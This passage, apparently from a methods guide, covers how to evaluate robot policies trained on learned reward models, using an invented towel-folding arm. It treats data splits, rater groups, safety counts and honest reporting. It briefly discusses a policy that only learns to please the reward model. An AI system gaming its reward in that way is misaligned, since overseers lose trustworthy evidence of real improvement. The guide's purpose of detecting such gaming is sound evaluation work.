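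Because training a towel-folding policy from random weights on a real arm would be impractical, the developers could start with the policy they had before P1, train it on the archive with the frozen reward model's current scores, and ask raters to compare the result with P4. Poor results could come from the training method as well as the reward model, so they should also train a version without the scores. If the version trained with the scores is no better, the developers should be wary of using that reward model for later policies. Even if the new policy does well, they still need evidence that the reward model can distinguish two good policies.

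### Keeping training and test data apart

The developers should divide the rollouts into training and test sets before anyone compares them, then draw pairs only within each set so that no answers are wasted. If they reserve a third of the rollouts for testing but draw 600 pairs from the full collection, about 267 pairs will contain only training rollouts, 67 will contain only test rollouts, and the other 266 will mix the two and be unusable for either purpose.

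The answers used for choosing settings must also stay out of the final test, as with the regularisation penalty. Torne and colleagues, for example, kept the reward model with the highest validation accuracy from the first 500 passes through the data, and that accuracy partly reflects luck. The towel developers might divide their answers as follows (all numbers are invented):

| Round | Fitting the reward model or training a policy | Choosing settings | Final test |
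|---|---|---|---|
| 1: P1 and P2 | 340 | 60 | 200 |
| 2: P3 with P1 and P2 | 180 | 40 | 80 |

Reserving answers from every round lets the developers see whether a model that does well on P1 and P2 also does well on P3. They should report each round's results separately, since the 200 older test answers could otherwise hide a drop in accuracy on the 80 newer ones.

The developers should reserve some raters whose answers are never used to fit the model. To check whether the model has learned the tastes of a few people, they can ask the reserved raters and the usual ones to judge the same test pairs. If the model matches 80% of the usual raters' answers but only 65% of the reserved raters' answers, and both groups are equally consistent, it has probably learned preferences that other people don't share.

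The towels held out from the reward model should also be held out from the policy's training. Otherwise P4 may be tested only on towels it was trained on, and the results will not show how it handles new ones.

Old failures should stay in the fitting data after the policy stops failing in those ways. As new rounds add more good folds, random samples will give the reward model fewer and fewer heaps and dropped corners. The developers can prevent this by drawing a fixed share of each batch, which might be a quarter, from failed attempts, much as Cabi and colleagues drew a quarter of each batch from the task they were training. The test data also need some failures, with accuracy on them reported separately, because a later policy may start failing in an old way again.

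Once developers use a test set's results to choose a model, the test set no longer gives an independent estimate of that model's accuracy. Suppose they fit 20 reward models, each of which is right on 80% of pairs, and test them all on the same 100 answers. If the models' errors are independent, the best one will appear to be right about 87% of the time. Models fitted to similar data make similar errors, so the overestimate would usually be smaller, but it would not disappear.

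They should therefore record every use of the test set. Once they have used it to pick a reward model, a checkpoint or a training method, they can move its answers into the fitting data and reserve new answers from the next round for testing. They can use most answers twice without compromising the test, as long as they use the comparisons of P4 to judge P4 before training P5 on them.

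## Interpreting and reporting a claim that the new policy is better

A claim that P3 is better than P2 could mean that raters prefer it, that it completes the task more often, that it is safer, or that the reward model gives it a higher score. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

To claim that raters prefer P3, the developers need blind comparisons with matched starts. These comparisons don't show that P3 completes the task, because raters may prefer one failure to another. In one session run by Atreya and colleagues, neither policy put a cloth on a screwdriver. The evaluator preferred the one that left the cloth beside a banana, since the other left it near neither the banana nor the screwdriver. In another session, both policies almost finished, and the evaluator chose the more decisive one because the other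 had come that close "by chance after multiple attempts".

Raters can also prefer a policy that succeeds less often, as they did with Ding and colleagues' more human-like robot hands. In an extreme case from *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), a scripted user in a simulated delivery task wants the object put down just outside the target zone, so a robot that does what the user wants fails the task. But preference and success can improve together. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, cites GRAPE, a 2024 system that learned from preferences and was reported to succeed more often and have fewer collisions.

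Combining preference and success in one number makes it hard to see which has changed. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robot behaviour, reports a success rate and a preference score, but the preference score counts a satisfied preference only if the task succeeds. A policy that succeeds in 60% of episodes and satisfies the user completely when it succeeds scores 0.60. So does a policy that succeeds in 80% and earns three-quarters satisfaction when it succeeds. Dividing each preference score by the success rate gives the average satisfaction in successful episodes, which is 1.00 for the first policy and 0.75 for the second.

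A claim about success needs a criterion written down before the trials. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three members of their team watching a robot pour ice into a sink, then hesitate over the table, put the cup down and tip it over. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success.

A claim about safety needs a count of unsafe events and a count of the occasions when one could have happened. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) defines rules for simulated robots, such as keeping a steady grip on an object until releasing it, and uses software to check every moment of a rollout against them. It divides the number of violations by the number of times the rule applied, because a robot that never picks up an object has no chance to drop one.

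In the towel example, suppose P2 grips the cloth 400 times and pulls too hard 20 times, while P3 grips it 900 times in the same number of hours and pulls too hard 36 times (these counts are invented). P3 is safer per grip, at 4% against 5%, but a person working beside it would be exposed to nearly twice as many hard pulls. The developers should report hard pulls both per grip and per hour.

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies on two sets of tasks. On the tabletop tasks, policies that succeeded more often broke fewer rules per opportunity, with a correlation of −0.99. On the kitchen tasks the correlation was +0.66, and the researchers conclude from this that the most capable policies can be the least safe. But that figure comes from only five policies, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to nearly 1. Wan and colleagues write that benchmarks of this kind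 all show that policies completing more tasks are not safer. That claim is too strong given the tabletop result.

Better evidence shows that a successful rollout can still be unsafe. Failed rollouts carried 1.7 to 7 times as much risk per opportunity as successful ones, but successful rollouts also included rule violations. On plating and serving tasks, the violation rate was about 0.10 in successful rollouts and 0.06 overall, although the successes may have come from riskier tasks or policies.

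A higher reward-model score alone is not evidence that raters prefer P3. Tien and colleagues' reward models gave higher totals to policies that were far worse at the task. The developers also have to show that the model's scores agree with raters' preferences on clips of P3, and they need stronger evidence if they trained P3 to raise that score.

### An audit of P3

In this invented example, the developers find that P3's average reward-model score is higher than P2's. Paid raters compare 20-second clips from 100 matched pairs of rollouts, one comparison per pair, and prefer P3 in 60. In a separate test with a written success criterion, P3 succeeds in 30 of 50 rollouts and P2 in 32 of 50.

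The preference result is encouraging but borderline, since its 95% interval starts at about 50%. The success rates are 60% for P3 and 64% for P2, and the margin on the difference is about 19 percentage points either way. If every success rate is equally likely before the trials, the probability that P3's true success rate is higher is about 34%. Kress-Gazit and colleagues make the same kind of calculation for their policies. The trials are therefore slight evidence that P2 succeeds more often, but too weak to justify choosing a policy.

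The rise in reward score adds little evidence that P3 is better, because the developers fitted the reward model to clips of P1 and P2. They could make the score more informative by using the model to predict the winner of each of the 100 new pairs. If the model predicts 85 wins for P3 and raters give P3 only 60, the model overrates P3.

The strongest statement these results allow is something like this:

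> Raters probably prefer P3's clips to P2's. In 100 blind, matched comparisons, paid raters chose P3 60 times (95% interval 50% to 69%). P3 completed the task in 30 of 50 rollouts and P2 in 32 of 50, so we cannot tell which succeeds more often. The true difference could be as large as 15 percentage points in P3's favour or 23 in P2's. P3 also scores higher on a reward model fitted to earlier policies, which is weak evidence of improvement. We did not measure safety.

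The developers can't shorten this to "P3 is better", and they can't say that P3 is as reliable as P2 either. A drop of 23 points would matter a great deal to anyone who needs the robot to fold towels.

The most useful next measurement is to have someone who doesn't know which policy is which watch the full recordings behind the 100 pairs of clips, if the developers kept them, and mark each rollout as a success or a failure. This needs no robot time and, at an invented 90 seconds per rollout, takes five hours. It raises the number of trials from 50 to 150 per policy and narrows the margin of error on the difference in success rates from about 19 percentage points to 11. Before relying on these verdicts, the developers should use the 100 rollouts they have already judged to check that judging from video gives the same answers as inspecting the towel.

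If P3 completed the task in 82 of 150 rollouts and P2 in 100 of 150, the developers would have to report that raters prefer P3's clips but that P3 completes the task less often. If the two rates stayed close, the developers should not keep testing until one is clearly higher. Detecting a true difference of four percentage points would take about 2,300 rollouts of each policy.

Marking the recordings would also help explain the preference. Suppose the success rates are again 60% and 64%, and raters always choose a success over a failure. At least two quite different sets of results would give P3 its 60 wins:

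| Outcome of the pair | Pairs | P3's wins if it folds more neatly | P3's wins if it fails more tidily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 46 | 36 | 24 |
| Only P3 succeeds | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Only P2 succeeds | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither succeeds | 22 | 10 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 |

P3 wins 78% of the pairs in which both policies finish if it folds more neatly, but 52% if its only improvement is that it fails more tidily. In the second case, its owner would get towels folded no better than before.

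Two policies with similar success rates can also behave very differently. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give a sample report on two policies that put an energy bar on a tray. They did not name a winner, because one policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and the other in 14. But six of the first policy's seven failures came from missing or dropping the bar. The second policy picked up the bar all 20 times, and in its six failures it then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. A developer would fix the two policies in different ways, and a user might mind one kind of failure much more than the other.

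### Whose preferences

The audit specifies "paid raters" because a different group might have chosen differently. Developers are the easiest people to ask, but they know what is difficult for the arm and may admire a clever recovery that a customer would see as dithering. Kress-Gazit and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the people who demonstrate the task away from the evaluation, because they know how to arrange the scene so that the robot does well. In RoboArena, evaluators earn credits they can use to test their own policies. Blinding stops them from favouring those policies, but the evaluators in the 2025 study still came from academic laboratories, and their preferences may not match those of customers who want a robot to fold their laundry.

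Paid raters are further from the project, but they usually watch the robot on a screen. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), the same participants judged the same 25 pairs of robot movements in virtual reality and on flat screens. Some of their preferences differed, and in those cases they chose shorter, more direct routes on the flat screen, even though these could bring the robot closer to a person. Although the study concerned navigation, and virtual reality differs from standing next to a robot, the result is a good reason to ask some people who have been in the room with the towel arm before claiming that users will like P3.

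A claim about users should be based on a sample that resembles the people who will live or work with the robot. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designed a robot's signals and then used the robot to find things. The paper reports that they were 19 to 43 years old, so readers can see that the study provides little evidence of what a 75-year-old would want.

An overall win rate can also hide people who consistently disagree with the majority. Suppose ten people each judged ten of the towel pairs. Six are developers who each chose P3 nine times. The other four work in a laundry, where two chose P3 once and two chose it twice. P3 still wins 60 of the 100 judgments. If everyone had the same 60% chance of choosing P3, a given person would choose it two times or fewer only about 1% of the time, so four such people out of ten would be very unlikely. The developers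 should then ask both groups to judge some of the pairs again a few weeks later. If the laundry workers still choose P2 about as often, they have a stable preference for it, and collecting more answers from developers will raise P3's win rate without changing that preference.

Good evidence of such a split among real robot users is scarce. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), 14 of 32 participants preferred one version of a robot's behaviour, 15 preferred the other and three had no clear preference. Averaging their answers would make the choice look unimportant, although it may have mattered to nearly everyone. But neither version had a majority, and each person answered only once, so we can't tell whether the preferences were stable.

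The simulated delivery task in *Who Taught the Robot That?* has a majority and a stable minority because the researchers wrote the users' preferences themselves. A wall with a low gap and a high gap blocks the robot's path. Users B and C want the robot to go through the high gap, and user A wants it to go through the low one. Following the majority would always disappoint A, and aiming for the average of the two gaps could send the robot into the wall. The example shows why one pooled preference can be a poor target, but not how often real people divide like this.

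A separate model for each person is not always the best choice. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compared three approaches with simulated users: one pooled model, one model per user, and one model for each group of users with similar preferences. Individual models benefited from more answers per user, while group models performed well with few. The pooled model was competitive on an egalitarian measure when there were few answers, but did worse as the number of conflicting answers grew. With only ten raters, the towel developers should at least report the two groups' win rates separately. If the arm serves one household at a time, they could also let its owner choose between speed and neatness.

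### What to report

Wan and colleagues propose nine metrics for checking an automatic judge such as a reward model. The metrics don't establish that a policy is good, so the developers need them alongside guidance on testing policies, such as that of Kress-Gazit and colleagues. This list draws on both, with additions on safety and on the raters:

| What to report | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
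| The success criterion, written before the trials | That P3 succeeds more often, when the evaluator was just more generous to it |
| The number of independent rollouts behind every rate | That 3 successes in 5 are as convincing as 60 in 100 |
| The starting arrangements, dates and order of trials | That P3 folds better, when it had easier towels or better light |
| The kinds of failure and how often each occurred | That two policies with equal success rates are interchangeable |
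| Unsafe events and the number of opportunities for them | That an arm is safe, when it hardly did anything |
| Who the raters were, what they saw, and each group's win rate | That users like P3, when only its developers do |
| How often raters agree with each other and with the reward model, with the number of answers | That the reward model is wrong, when the raters themselves disagree |
| The reward model's errors in each direction, on real clips of P3 | That good average accuracy rules out a bias towards P3 |
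| The reward gain beside the gain found by independent evaluators, and the model's error rate before and after training | That P3 improved, when it only learned to please the reward model |

Starting arrangements and test dates can decide a result. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the team ran it eight more times from the same arrangements, and it failed every time. If they had tested a new policy only after the reorganisation, they might have blamed the policy for the effect of the change in the room.

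Readers also need to know what the error bars mean. *Mulligan* (2026) reports intervals of one standard error on each side, which for P3's 30 successes in 50 would run from 53% to 67%. The 95% interval runs from 46% to 72%. Both are legitimate, but a reader who mistakes the first for the second will think the result is much more precise than it is. Like the Toyota team's intervals, *Mulligan*'s leave out the variation between training runs.

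### How much reporting is enough

A team that saves several checkpoints a week can't do all of this for each one. If, hypothetically, a rollout takes 90 seconds and resetting the towel takes two minutes, then 150 rollouts of each of two policies would occupy the robot and an operator for 17.5 hours. Most checkpoints are discarded within days. A team that fully audited each one would do less training and probably end up with a worse policy.

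The objection holds for rollouts and raters but is much weaker for record-keeping. Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that filling in a short form about each attempt is worth the extra work, since an operator has to stand by during a real-robot trial anyway. Several of the metrics that Wan and colleagues propose use numbers that researchers have usually measured already.

For an internal check, a reasonable minimum is a written criterion, about 20 matched rollouts of each policy in mixed order, the raw counts, a few words on each failure, a note of anything unsafe, and the saved videos. With the same invented times, this takes about two hours and 20 minutes. The margin on the difference is around 30 percentage points, so the check will detect a broken policy but not a slightly worse one. That is acceptable if the developers use the result only to decide what to try next and label it as a screening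 test. But they should test an arm's safety properly before it works near people, even if they never publish anything.

A published claim should meet the full list, using new trials and raters who had no part in choosing P3. The report should also say how many checkpoints the developers screened, because the best of 20 will usually look better in the screening test than it is. If the developers trained P3 on the reward model, they should search for bad clips that the model scores highly and publish what they find. *Mulligan* sets a good example for the rest. It kept the assignment of policies sealed until each session had ended, and it released the outcome, starting states and video of every evaluation episode behind the comparisons so that readers can check the verdicts themselves.
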